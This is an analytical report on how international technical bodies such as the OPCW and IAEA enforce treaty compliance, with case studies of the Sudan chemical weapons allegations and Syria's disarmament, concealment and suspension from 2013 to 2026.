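# Enforcement powers of international technical bodies and how often they have compelled compliance

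## What enforcement powers are and how success is counted

International technical bodies are organisations that states create by treaty to oversee a specialised field, such as chemical weapons, nuclear material or civil aviation. Most of them both check whether governments keep their treaty promises and respond, within limits, when one does not. None of them commands police or troops, so they have to rely on votes, publicity, the withdrawal of help and the willingness of other states to act.

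*Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance* (Trapp and Tang, 2021), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, defines compliance as a state meeting its obligations under a particular treaty. Enforcement is any measure other states take to secure or restore compliance, from a formal request to a penalty. Verification is the separate task of gathering and checking the evidence, through declarations, inspections or remote monitoring.

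### Four bodies

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague oversees the 1997 ban on making, holding and using chemical weapons. It has 193 member states according to Trapp and Tang, or 194 according to *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, a profile by the American non-profit NTI. All members vote in the OPCW's Conference, which elects a 41-member Executive Council to handle most compliance matters.

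The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna promotes civil nuclear power and runs safeguards, the system of accounting and inspection that checks whether nuclear material has gone into weapons. The IAEA's *States' Participation in Major Agreements* lists 182 members as of November 2026. The agency's 35-seat Board of Governors judges compliance.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets rules for international flight under the Chicago Convention of 1944. Its 193 member states meet in an Assembly, and a 36-member Council decides disputes between them.

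The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has 198 parties, including the European Union, and phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A small secretariat collects the figures parties report, a committee of ten parties examines failures to comply, and the Meeting of the Parties decides how to respond.

### Who gathers evidence, who judges and who punishes

In most of these bodies, a secretariat of permanent expert staff gathers evidence, and a political organ (a board, council or conference of member states) decides whether that evidence amounts to a breach. Other states or the UN Security Council have to apply any severe penalty.

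Under the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy any breach it finds, and must inform all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out a similar process and bars staff from taking instructions from any government. Separating inspection from judgment appeals to states because they get evidence from people who do not answer to a rival government, and still decide for themselves whether there was a breach. It also means that a solid technical case can fail in a vote.

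ICAO departs from the pattern, since a dispute there starts with a complaint by one state against another and needs no inspector's report.

Unlike the technical bodies, the Security Council can order every UN member to cut trade, freeze assets or ban travel, and it can authorise force. It has fifteen members. Under the UN Charter, a substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Any of these five can therefore veto a decision by voting against it, but abstaining does not count as a veto.

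A permanent member of the Security Council can use its veto to shield an ally or itself, even when the Council is considering sanctions over that member's own conduct. ICAO, by contrast, bars members of its own Council from voting on disputes to which they are parties. The OPCW has no veto either, and Trapp and Tang explain that its drafters wanted a majority to be able to act against a violator without obstruction by privileged states. Referring a case to the Security Council therefore gives five governments a veto they didn't have in the technical body. If one of them protects a state, that state can lose every vote in The Hague or Vienna and still face no binding sanctions.

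### The ladder of powers

The available measures escalate in seven steps. No body has all seven, and a body can skip steps. The chemical weapons treaty, for example, does not match types of breach to types of sanction. Trapp and Tang describe a case-by-case judgement based on the state's willingness to correct the problem and the damage if it does not.

The mildest enforcement power is the request for information. OPCW staff who notice a gap in a state's declaration first raise it with that state, and they must report any doubt they cannot resolve to the Executive Council. The Council can then ask the government to correct the problem by a set date. A state that misses the deadline can face suspension.

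The next power is inspection. The IAEA's Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for safeguarded material. The agency can also seek a special inspection, in addition to routine ones, when a state's information is inadequate. The OPCW's strongest tool is the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in a member state at another member's request. The inspected state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the visit, but according to NTI this takes a three-quarters vote, or 31 of its 41 members. These legal rights are broad, but inspectors still need the government to let them in. If it refuses, the body can treat the refusal as a further breach and escalate, but it cannot force entry. The Montreal Protocol has no inspectorate and relies on the figures that parties submit.

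A non-compliance finding is a formal decision by a political organ that a state has broken its obligations. The IAEA's Board decides by a simple majority of those present and voting. The OPCW's Executive Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A legal analysis, *The Compliance Provisions*, notes that the chemical weapons treaty does not directly say who makes the finding, but leaves the OPCW's organs enough room to make it. The equivalent step at ICAO resembles a lawsuit. According to the treaty articles in ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, if negotiation fails to settle a disagreement, a state involved can apply to the Council for a ruling, and the loser can appeal to an arbitral tribunal or an international court.

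A member whose rights are suspended loses its vote or its eligibility for office, but its obligations continue. Under *Article XII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference may suspend a state that has missed the Executive Council's deadline, and the suspension lasts until the state acts. The IAEA's General Conference can suspend a member that has "persistently violated" its undertakings, by a two-thirds vote and on the Board's recommendation. Under ICAO's treaty, the Assembly "shall suspend" the vote of a state in default. But ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that states "may" do so, which suggests that the organisation does not treat the penalty as automatic. The parties to the Montreal Protocol list suspension of treaty rights among their possible responses, after assistance and cautions. At both the OPCW and the IAEA, the penalty that comes closest to automatic is for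 unpaid dues. A member that owes two years' contributions has no vote unless the other members make an exception.

The IAEA's Board can also impose a penalty of similar severity by cutting off nuclear assistance from the agency or another member and calling for the return of equipment and material. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat observe in *IAEA Safeguards Sanctions* that the agency's own sanctions all concern nuclear assistance and supplies. They threaten a government that relies on the agency's help but have little effect on one that has built its programme without it.

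Recommended collective measures rely on the other member states. If a breach may seriously damage the purpose of the chemical weapons ban, the Conference can recommend joint action, such as trade restrictions, but each government decides whether to follow. ICAO has a firmer power, although it applies to airlines and not to states. Its members have agreed to bar an airline from their airspace if the Council decides that the airline is not conforming to a final ruling. This is a market-access penalty, which works because others refuse trade, flights or finance.

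Referral means reporting the case to the Security Council. The IAEA's Statute requires its Board to report any non-compliance it finds. The OPCW's organs must also judge that the case is one of "particular gravity", and the Executive Council can go directly to the UN only if the case is urgent as well. Trapp and Tang note that this design assumes the Security Council will respond firmly and swiftly. ICAO's dispute articles and the Montreal Protocol's compliance procedure do not include referral.

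Expulsion is the most severe power and the rarest. The chemical weapons treaty forbids it, and the IAEA's Statute provides only for suspension. ICAO's convention has an article on expulsion, but the trigger is a United Nations decision to expel or debar the state, not a breach of aviation rules. The reluctance is justified because expulsion would free a violator from the duties the other members want it to keep, such as making declarations and accepting inspections.

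A body can therefore act alone to ask for information, order an inspection, make a finding, suspend a member's vote or stop its own aid. It can also issue a recommendation or a referral alone, but these have little effect on the state until other governments act on them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) goes further and states that the IAEA has no authority to take action directly. That claim is inconsistent with the Statute, which gives the agency powers over assistance and membership, but it is close to right about what the agency can do to a determined government with its own nuclear industry.

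### Episodes and outcomes

This report measures how often enforcement works by counting episodes. An episode is one state's formally raised breach of one set of obligations, followed to its outcome. A breach is formally raised when it reaches the body through the body's own procedures, so an accusation in the press does not qualify. A formal finding of non-compliance is not required, because political organs sometimes avoid the term and a count of findings alone would miss those cases. For example, when several states missed the final 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons, the OPCW set them reporting duties and timetables without calling anyone non-compliant, as Trapp and Tang recount. A state that breaks two treaties has two episodes, and a relapse counts as a new episode only if the body formally raises it again.

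Each episode gets one of six labels:

- *Complied after the body's own penalty or threat.* The state returned to compliance after a suspension, a loss of aid, or a finding or deadline with such a penalty behind it.
- *Complied after compliance assistance.* Money, equipment or expertise came first.
- *Complied after outside pressure.* Other states or the Security Council used sanctions, force or a bargain.
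- *Complied after a change of government.* New rulers reversed the policy.
- *Did not comply.* The state left the treaty, or the matter ended without a return to compliance.
- *Still open.* The breach continues or remains unresolved, and the body is still pursuing it.

Any of the four "complied" labels can carry the qualifier "temporary", for a state that later went back on its return.

The labels record what happened before a government returned to compliance, not necessarily what caused the return. Compliance counts as compelled only if the evidence ties the return to a penalty or the threat of one. A government that would have corrected its conduct anyway may fall under the label for the body's own penalty or threat, but its compliance does not count as compelled.

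Norland, an invented state, belongs to a treaty banning a certain pesticide. Inspectors find an undeclared factory there. The treaty's council gives Norland 90 days to close it, Norland misses the deadline, and the conference suspends its vote. Nothing changes for two years, and the episode is still open. Then Norland's neighbours stop buying its crops, and eight months later it closes the factory and lets inspectors confirm the closure. The label becomes "complied after outside pressure". Three years later Norland restarts production, and the label becomes "complied after outside pressure (temporary)". The suspension is not credited with the closure, even though it came first, because it had no effect for two years.

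### What a count leaves out

Any such list leaves out undetected breaches. Wasil and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty that had no formal inspections, and it took defectors to expose the programme. Bodies with inspectors presumably miss less, but nobody knows how much. No body can compel a state to end a breach that nobody has noticed, so leaving out hidden cases makes the share of breaches that ended in compelled compliance look higher than it is.

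Deterrence, by contrast, makes the record understate success, because a government that decides not to cheat for fear of being caught leaves no file. Suppose that 100 governments are tempted to cheat, fear of exposure deters 95, and one of the five that cheat backs down under threat. The record would show one success in five, although the treaty had kept or brought 96 of the 100 into compliance. The states that do appear in the record are also likely to be the stubborn ones, which knew the penalties and cheated anyway. Deterrence also makes an unused power hard to assess. No member had ever requested a challenge inspection when Trapp and Tang wrote, which could mean either that the threat of one had deterred all cheating or that no member dared to request one.

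The hardest problem is establishing why a government complied. Penalties, private bargaining, elections and changes of mind tend to occur together, and a government that gave in to pressure has good reason to deny it. If Norland's agriculture minister had lost office a month before the factory closed, one observer would credit the boycott and another the new minister, and the dates alone could not show who was right. Scholars also disagree about whether states generally comply because they fear penalties or because they are able and willing to. When the evidence in a real case is divided in this way, this report labels the case according to the better-supported explanation, names the rival explanation, and does not count the case as compelled compliance.

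## The OPCW's inspection powers and the allegations against Sudan

OPCW inspectors make three kinds of visit. Routine inspections, the only kind held on a regular schedule, cover plants and depots that the government itself has declared. Challenge inspections cover any place that another member has named. Investigations of alleged use follow a reported attack, and inspectors interview witnesses, take samples and study medical records.

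### Routine inspections and late destruction

The OPCW inspected chemical plants 200 times in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Eleven inspections were at facilities handling Schedule 1 chemicals, the treaty's list of agents with little or no peaceful use. Another 59 were at plants with chemicals from two less restrictive lists, and 130 were at ordinary producers of organic chemicals. The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026, but the Director-General warned that travel costs and worsening security might prevent it from completing them all.

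Inspectors at these plants mostly find clerical errors, such as an out-of-date declaration or a wrong production figure, and governments tend to correct them without a vote. No inspection of a declared plant has led the Council to announce that a state was secretly making weapons there. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, lists informal clarification, technical help and target dates among the OPCW's responses to shortfalls, and judges that this approach worked well until the chemical attacks in Syria.

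The target dates mattered most for states that were late destroying their declared weapons. The treaty gave them until April 2007 and allowed extensions only to 29 April 2012. Albania, which had disclosed 16 tons in 2003, told the Executive Council two days before the 2007 deadline that it would miss it, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out. It never applied for an extension, so it was in breach until it finished that July with American money and contractors.

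Russia, the United States and Libya obtained extensions to 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons, then missed that deadline too. The treaty has no provision for a later one. In December 2011 the member states voted, with only Iran against, to leave the obligation in force and add reporting duties. Each of the three had to set a completion date, report to every regular Council session and accept visits. Russia finished in September 2017. Libya, where civil war had interrupted the work, shipped out its last chemicals in 2016, and a German plant had destroyed them by January 2018. The United States finished in July 2023, and the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) reports that this completed the destruction of all declared stockpiles.

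None of the four lost a vote or any other right. Leniency made sense because nobody disputed the quantities, inspectors were watching the work, and the delays came from engineering, money and war, which suspending their votes would not have fixed. It also spared the members a confrontation with Moscow and Washington. It is hard to tell which mattered more, because no weak state ever missed the deadline without a decent excuse.

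Japan's abandoned munitions in China fall under looser rules, which let the Council adjust the dates. Japan had destroyed 149,378 of 174,417 declared items by the end of January 2026, according to the OPCW. The OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records 14 inspections of this work in 2025 and says the Council urged Japan to hurry.

Routine inspections start from what states declare, so they cannot find a programme that a government has left out. They also hardly cover chlorine. Filling a bomb with chlorine breaches the treaty as much as filling one with nerve agent does, but the drafters left chlorine off all the treaty's lists because every water utility needs it, and states do not declare the plants that make it.

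### A challenge inspection from request to report

Any member state can request a challenge inspection under Article IX of the treaty and Part X of its Verification Annex. It sends the request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The request must give the country and site to be inspected, the place where the team will enter the country, the treaty provision at issue and the information behind the suspicion. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and assembles a team.

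The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which it may do only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. Stopping a challenge inspection requires a three-quarters majority, so it goes ahead if eleven members decline to vote against it. A state's supporters therefore cannot block the inspection by withholding their votes, as they can with most other Council decisions.

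The accused government learns the location at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country. It must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of arrival. If it objects to the boundary that the accuser drew, the two sides can negotiate for up to 72 hours more. It must open the site no later than 108 hours after the team arrived. A government that uses all the time allowed therefore has five days from the first notice before inspectors enter. To limit what the government can remove in that time, the team may film the exits and check departing vehicles, though not private cars. Once inside, the inspectors have 84 hours unless the government agrees to more.

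A government that must admit an inspection team may still limit what the team sees. Under managed access, the government and the inspectors negotiate how to examine a site without exposing secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The government may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, switch off computers, let inspectors choose a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them, or, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to a room. If the suspect building were a hall in a radar factory, for example, the owner could cover the radars and still let an inspector walk the floor, look for tanks and ventilation, and take samples. If the government holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way.

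The government may ask that sample analysis cover only chemicals on the treaty's lists and their breakdown products. This restriction would be a problem in a chlorine case because chlorine is not on the lists.

The Council then reviews the team's report and considers whether the state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right. If the accuser did, the Council can examine whether it should bear some of the cost.

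The public record contains no request for a challenge inspection from 1997, when the treaty took effect, to early December 2026. Trapp and Tang found none in 2021, and the Executive Council's reports for July 2025 and March 2026 list none. The staff still train for one and told the Council in July 2025 how ready they were, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025).

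### Investigations of alleged use

An OPCW member can use a challenge request to have inspectors investigate a reported attack in another country. Otherwise, an investigation starts when a state that believes it has been attacked asks the OPCW for help. This second route fails when the suspected attacker is the country's own army, because the victims have no government willing to ask on their behalf.

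States can also invite a technical assistance visit, which is less formal, and Ukraine has had three. The inspectors' reports confirmed that battlefield samples contained CS, a tear gas that the treaty bans as a method of warfare, but did not establish who used it. The OPCW has standing arrangements for naming perpetrators only in Syria, and the Director-General told the Council in March 2026 that member states would have to decide on any others case by case. In its statement on Sudan, the OPCW said the staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative".

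### The allegations against Sudan

Sudan joined the treaty in 1999. Its army has been at war with a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), since April 2023. In May 2025 the United States said it had determined that Sudan's government used chemical weapons in 2024. It then imposed sanctions, chiefly on exports and government credit. It did not publish its evidence or itself ask the OPCW to act.

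Three African members raised the allegations with the OPCW in The Hague. Mauritania's *Note Verbale* (2025), dated 4 June, asked the Executive Council to consider the assessments that other states had issued and to help clarify the situation. Chad and Benin followed within two weeks, and Guinea-Bissau wrote in support. All of them relied on the clarification procedure in Article IX, the mildest formal step that one member can take against another. The Council forwards the question to the accused state, which has ten days to reply. If the accuser finds the reply inadequate, it can request further clarification, a group of experts or a special session of the Council, and after 60 days a special session of the full Conference.

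Sudan answered by its deadline. The Council's chairperson forwarded the requests on 17 June and circulated Sudan's answers by 23 June. In July the Council noted the requests and the answers and decided to "remain seized of the matter", meaning it kept the item on its agenda. It did not judge whether the answers were true or sufficient, and Article IX does not require it to. At the March 2026 session, only Sudan, the United States and France spoke on the item.

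Sudan denies using chemical weapons and has asked to see the information behind the allegations. Its delegation argued in The Hague that the allegations could not be handled objectively without it, and the Sudan Tribune reported that Washington had expressed willingness to provide it. The Sudan Tribune's *Sudan continues engagement with Washington over chemical weapons claims* reported that the delegation told the Council in October 2025 that its contacts with Washington were continuing. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int’l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* reported that the government went further in July 2026 and said it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW in verifying the claims.

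allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) summarises new evidence made public in September 2026. On 5 September The Washington Post described documents, images and messages, supplied by Middle Eastern security officials, that pointed to a stock of 290 chemical munitions, the diversion of chlorine bought for civilian use, and two sites linked to making and testing weapons. More than two dozen intelligence officials, inspectors and human rights experts called the material credible, but cautioned that proof would require access to sites and witnesses. Days later Euronews published a 32-page report by former OPCW officials who had interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi. Two of the witnesses separately described a military aircraft and barrel-like objects over the Al-Jaili oil refinery in September 2024, when the RSF held it, after which about 20 workers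 developed breathing problems. The former officials found the accounts consistent and credible, but they did not conclude that chemical weapons had caused the injuries and could not identify the substance.

The evidence for making weapons therefore looks stronger than the evidence for using them. Gareth Williams, a former senior OPCW official, told The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, that adapting gas canisters to disperse a toxic gas would be a breach in itself. Lennie Phillips, a former OPCW investigator, thought the footage could well show a weapons programme but found too little information to tell whether anyone had used the bombs. The origin of the leaked material warrants some caution because several governments in the region have taken sides in the war.

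The OPCW's response still depends on Sudan's cooperation. On 23 November 2026, Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told the annual Conference that her staff had offered Sudan technical help investigating the reported stockpile, and she asked members to share any information they had, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026). Sudan's delegation told the same meeting, held nearly a year and a half after Mauritania's request, that a national committee had begun steps to verify the allegations. The account by Sudan's state news agency, in allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026), doesn't mention any findings from the committee or say whether Sudan accepted the offer.

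### Why no member has requested an inspection

States are usually said to avoid requesting challenge inspections because the accuser may be wrong, the target may retaliate with a request of its own, the request may expose intelligence, or the inspection may settle nothing. American conduct offers a way to test these explanations, because the United States has repeatedly accused OPCW members in public without requesting a challenge inspection of any of them. It told the OPCW in 2018 that Iran had not declared all its chemical weapons capabilities, and in 2019 that Myanmar might still hold weapons from the 1980s. It accused Russia in 2024 of using the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine, and made its accusation against Sudan in 2025.

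Fear of making a false accusation cannot be the only explanation, because the United States had already accused Sudan. But an inspection is riskier than a speech, which is difficult to refute, because finding nothing can embarrass the government that requested it.

Retaliation is a plausible worry with Russia, which could demand to see American military laboratories, and perhaps with Iran. It explains much less of the reluctance to request inspections of Myanmar or Sudan. Both have the same formal right to request an inspection in return, but the United States could easily tolerate one, and managed access would protect most of its secrets.

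The need to protect intelligence explains the lack of an inspection request fairly well for the first year of the Sudan case, when the American evidence was secret and Sudan was asking for it, but poorly for the period after September 2026. By then, any OPCW member could have based a request on published material that described particular sites, yet three months later no request was on record.

Of the four objections, the risk of an inconclusive result is the most convincing in Sudan's case. The reported attacks took place in 2024 and 2025, chlorine disperses quickly, and a cylinder of it in a warehouse may be meant for water treatment. Five days is long enough to move the munitions. Inspectors would also be working in a war zone, and if they found nothing, Sudan's government would cite their report as proof of its innocence. The objection is weaker for the alleged filling site and the 290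 munitions, because modified bomb casings are much harder to explain away than chlorine.

American restraint may have less to do with the design of the inspection than with the alternatives to it. The United States can impose sanctions under its own law without any OPCW finding, so it does not need inspectors to prove its case. In its March 2026 *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)*, it asked that Sudan declare its production facilities and munitions and let the OPCW verify their destruction, with American support. A surprise inspection could jeopardize such a deal. This explanation seems at least as good as any of the usual four, though it is inferred from American conduct and does not explain why Mauritania, Chad and Benin went no further than requesting clarification.

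### Council seats as a possible penalty

The same American statement threatened to "revisit our approach" to Sudan's seat on the Executive Council if Sudan did not resolve the matter quickly. Eight months later, on 24 November 2026, the Conference approved five countries other than Sudan for the African seats whose terms begin in May 2027: Morocco, Angola, Cameroon, Tanzania and Tunisia.

The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026) described the change as a rebuff. Al Bayan's *طرد سلطة البرهان خارج أسوار «منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية»* (2026) called it an expulsion. Both newspapers are Emirati, and Sudan's government accuses the United Arab Emirates of arming its enemy. "Expulsion" is wrong, because Sudan remains a member of the OPCW and keeps its Council seat until its term ends in May 2027.

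The evidence is mixed on whether the allegations kept Sudan from another term. The American warning and the timing suggest that they did, as does the fact that Angola, Cameroon and Morocco, elected alongside Sudan in 2024, all kept their seats. But Rwanda lost its seat in the same reshuffle without facing any such allegation, and Council seats ordinarily rotate within each region. Nothing published so far establishes why the African states chose these five candidates. A formal penalty is recorded in a decision, such as the Conference's suspension of Syria's rights in April 2021, which the Council lifted in July 2026 according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. No comparable decision exists for Sudan, and although its loss of the seat is consistent with a penalty, nobody can show that it was one.

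Russia's case is clearer. It has lost three consecutive elections to return to the Council, most recently in November 2025, when five Eastern European candidates competed for three seats. Slovenia won 122 votes, Slovakia 107 and Ukraine 99, according to Particle News' *Ukraine Slovakia Slovenia Win OPCW Council Seats as Russia Loses Bid Again*. Governments in that ballot had to choose other candidates over Russia, and three defeats in a row look like disapproval. But voters give no reasons, and some may have been punishing the invasion of Ukraine more than any breach of the chemical weapons treaty.

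There is also no sign that the defeats changed Russian conduct. Russia still attends and speaks at Council sessions as an observer. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom used Article IX to demand clarification about the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. They had concluded that he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in frogs. The Council kept the matter on its agenda, as it had done with Sudan.

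### Outcomes

These cases include six episodes. Foreign money and equipment helped Albania, Libya and Russia destroy their stockpiles, so all three count as compliance after assistance, although Russia paid for most of its own programme. Libya also changed government in 2011, but destruction had begun under the old one.

The United States fits the scheme worst. It paid its own costs and faced no outside sanctions, so the only label left is a deadline backed by a penalty, which applies because the Conference could in principle have suspended its rights. Its return to compliance is better explained by domestic law, since Congress had set its own 2023 deadline by statute.

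| Episode | OPCW response | Outcome | Compelled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania, missed 2007 deadline | Continued monitoring | Complied after compliance assistance (2007) | No |
| Russia, missed 2012 deadline | Completion date and reporting | Complied after compliance assistance (2017) | No |
| Libya, missed 2012 deadline | Completion date and reporting | Complied after compliance assistance (2018) | No |
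| United States, missed 2012 deadline | Completion date and reporting | Complied after the body's own penalty or threat (2023) | No |
| Sudan, alleged chemical weapons, raised 2025 | Clarification, offer of assistance | Still open | No |
| Russia, Navalny poisoning, raised 2026 | Clarification | Still open | No |

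## Syria and the OPCW, 2013 to 2026

Syria is the only member whose rights the OPCW has suspended. It joined in 2013 to avoid American air strikes and gave up a large declared stockpile, but it hid part of its programme and kept using chemical weapons in its civil war. The other members took away its vote in 2021 and restored it in 2026, nineteen months after rebels overthrew the government responsible.

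### Disarmament under threat of air strikes

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, and killed more than 1,000 people by American estimates. President Bashar al-Assad's government blamed the rebels. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, but on 14 September the American and Russian foreign ministers agreed in Geneva on a plan to eliminate its chemical weapons instead. Syria, which had stayed outside the chemical weapons treaty since 1997, joined the same day. L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026) attributes Syria's decision to join to pressure from both powers and the wish to avert air strikes.

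Two decisions on 27 September turned the plan into obligations. The OPCW's Executive Council set a timetable running to mid-2014, and the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2118, which required Syria to cooperate with inspectors. In the resolution, the Security Council promised measures under Chapter VII, the part of the UN Charter that allows sanctions and force, if Syria broke its terms. But the Security Council would have to vote on those measures separately, and Russia could veto them. *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (Abdulghany, 2026) describes the resolution as one under Chapter VII, which overstates its strength.

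Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which the OPCW and the UN removed in a joint mission. Uzumcu (2024), the OPCW's Director-General at the time, recalls that the UN wanted to run the operation until its Secretary-General proposed sharing it. More than thirty countries and the European Union contributed money. Foreign ships carried the chemicals out of the port of Latakia, and an American crew neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous ones at sea. The last shipment left on 23 June 2014, more than four months late. Plants in Europe and the United States had destroyed the remaining chemicals by January 2016. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

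After sixteen years of failed diplomacy, the threat of force had therefore led Syria to give up chemical weapons within ten months, but it gave up only those it chose to declare.

### Hidden weapons and continued attacks

OPCW staff began to find gaps in the declaration in 2014. Over the next decade they reported 26 problems, and Syria amended its declaration 20 times to admit things it had left out. Syria had listed one production plant as never used, but the inspectors' samples indicated that workers there had made nerve agent or loaded it into weapons.

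The attacks also continued. The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* (2021), an analysis on a disarmament blog, puts them at over 300 between 2014 and 2018, most of them with chlorine. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission, which could establish whether an attack had taken place but had no mandate to name the attacker. In August 2015 the UN and the OPCW set up a joint investigation with that mandate. It blamed Syrian forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

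These findings tested the promise in Resolution 2118. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over the earlier attacks. That November, weeks after the finding on Khan Shaykhun, Russia ended the joint investigation by vetoing an extension of its mandate.

Russia had no veto at the OPCW. At a special session in June 2018, the members voted 82 to 24 to create their own Investigation and Identification Team (IIT). Its job was to name those responsible for attacks in Syria that the joint investigation had not already attributed.

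Syria obstructed all of this work. After a chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018, fact-finders reached Damascus within a week but waited another week to see the site, while Syria and Russia cited security problems. Assad's government never let the IIT into the country. From the spring of 2021 it refused a visa to the lead technical expert of the team checking its declaration, and full consultations stopped for about two years. In *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the OPCW's Executive Council described the period as "more than 11 years of obstruction". No member responded to the obstruction by requesting a challenge inspection.

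### Attribution without access

The IIT had to work from outside Syria to identify the attackers. It used satellite images, video, bomb fragments and advice from weapons specialists in addition to the usual interviews, medical evidence and samples. Its first report, published in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Latamenah in March 2017. The team concluded that Su-22 jets from Shayrat airbase had dropped sarin bombs on 24 and 30 March, and that a helicopter from Hama had dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of a hospital on 25 March. The three attacks affected at least 106 people.

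Syria's disarmament helped the investigators because the OPCW had sampled the sarin ingredients that Syria surrendered in 2014, and chemists could compare those samples with residues from later attacks. Syrian sarin also contained hexamine, a stabilising additive that Abdulghany describes as a technical signature of the government's production process. The use of aircraft further narrowed the list of possible perpetrators, because the rebels had no air force.

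The IIT's method has limits. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds", which is lower than a criminal conviction requires. Many witnesses came from areas that Assad's forces were bombing, and some samples passed through other hands before the OPCW received them. Russia still rejects the findings. It told the Security Council in September 2026 that it had seen no clear, verifiable evidence, and that extremist groups had also used toxic chemicals in Syria, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

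Russia is right that extremist groups used chemical weapons, and the IIT blamed the Islamic State group for a 2015 attack on Marea. But that does not explain bombs dropped from jets, and later evidence also supports the IIT's work. In its fifth report, published in January 2026, the team again blamed the Syrian air force, for a 2016 attack in Kafr Zeita. This time it had access to Syrian territory and government documents. The joint investigation and the IIT have now attributed ten attacks between 2014 and 2018 to Assad's forces.

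### From ultimatum to suspension

The Latamenah report gave the OPCW's members the basis for a penalty under Article XII. They reasoned that Syria could not have dropped sarin in 2017 if it had declared and destroyed its whole arsenal. On 9 July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Latamenah and every chemical weapon it still had, and to resolve the problems with its original declaration. If Syria failed, the Council would recommend action to the full Conference.

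Assad's government had always denied using chemical weapons, so it could comply only by admitting that it had lied. The Trench argues that the government chose to keep lying. On 14 October 2020 the Director-General reported that Syria had completed none of the three measures.

The pandemic had split that year's Conference into two sittings. At the second, members voted on 21 April 2021 to suspend Syria's rights, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. Abstentions do not count toward the total in the Conference, so the proposal needed two-thirds of 102 votes, or 68.

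The 87 states that voted in favour made up less than half the membership, because 57 members were absent, had not registered or had lost their vote over unpaid dues. African states cast eleven votes in favour and one against, but sixteen abstained. But opposition had fallen from 24 votes to 15 since the vote that created the IIT. Eight former opponents, including India and South Africa, abstained this time, and only two, Botswana and the Philippines, voted in favour.

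The decision, set out in the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), suspended Syria's rights to vote in the Conference and the Executive Council, stand for election to the Council, and hold office in any OPCW organ. Abdulghany points out that Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents. The Conference would restore the rights once the Director-General reported that Syria had completed all three measures from July 2020.

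The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in spring 2021, and Syria completed none of the steps required to restore them in the three and a half years before Assad fell. A dispute over a visa for an OPCW expert began that same spring. In July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that an air strike had destroyed two chlorine cylinders from the Douma attack, which it had moved to a site about 60 kilometres away after inspectors told it not to. Small OPCW teams visited in 2023 and consultations later resumed, but Syria still did not submit a complete declaration.

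In November 2023 the Conference called for collective measures, the next power in Article XII. It recommended that members stop certain chemicals, equipment and technology from reaching Syria's programme, and that they support criminal investigations of the attacks. Western governments had already imposed much heavier sanctions on Syria, so the recommendation probably added little pressure.

### Access after Assad's fall

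Rebels led by Ahmed al-Sharaa, now Syria's president, took Damascus on 8 December 2024. The Director-General visited in February 2025, and the new authorities accepted all of the OPCW's mandates, including the IIT's. Inspection teams began work in March. Assad had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW suspected over 100 more.

The new government issued visas quickly and opened sites to inspectors. In January 2026 it handed over 34 sealed boxes holding more than 50,000 pages of documents. Interviews with former weapons experts led inspectors to a military base near Aleppo, where they expected to find 75 undeclared gas cylinders.

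The OPCW had asked Syria to keep the cylinders in place, but officials said that someone had removed them on Christmas Eve and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors found parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders, and the army opened an investigation. The removal looks more like disorder than concealment, since Syrian officials took the inspectors to the scrapyard themselves, but the OPCW lost evidence and could not verify what had been in the cylinders.

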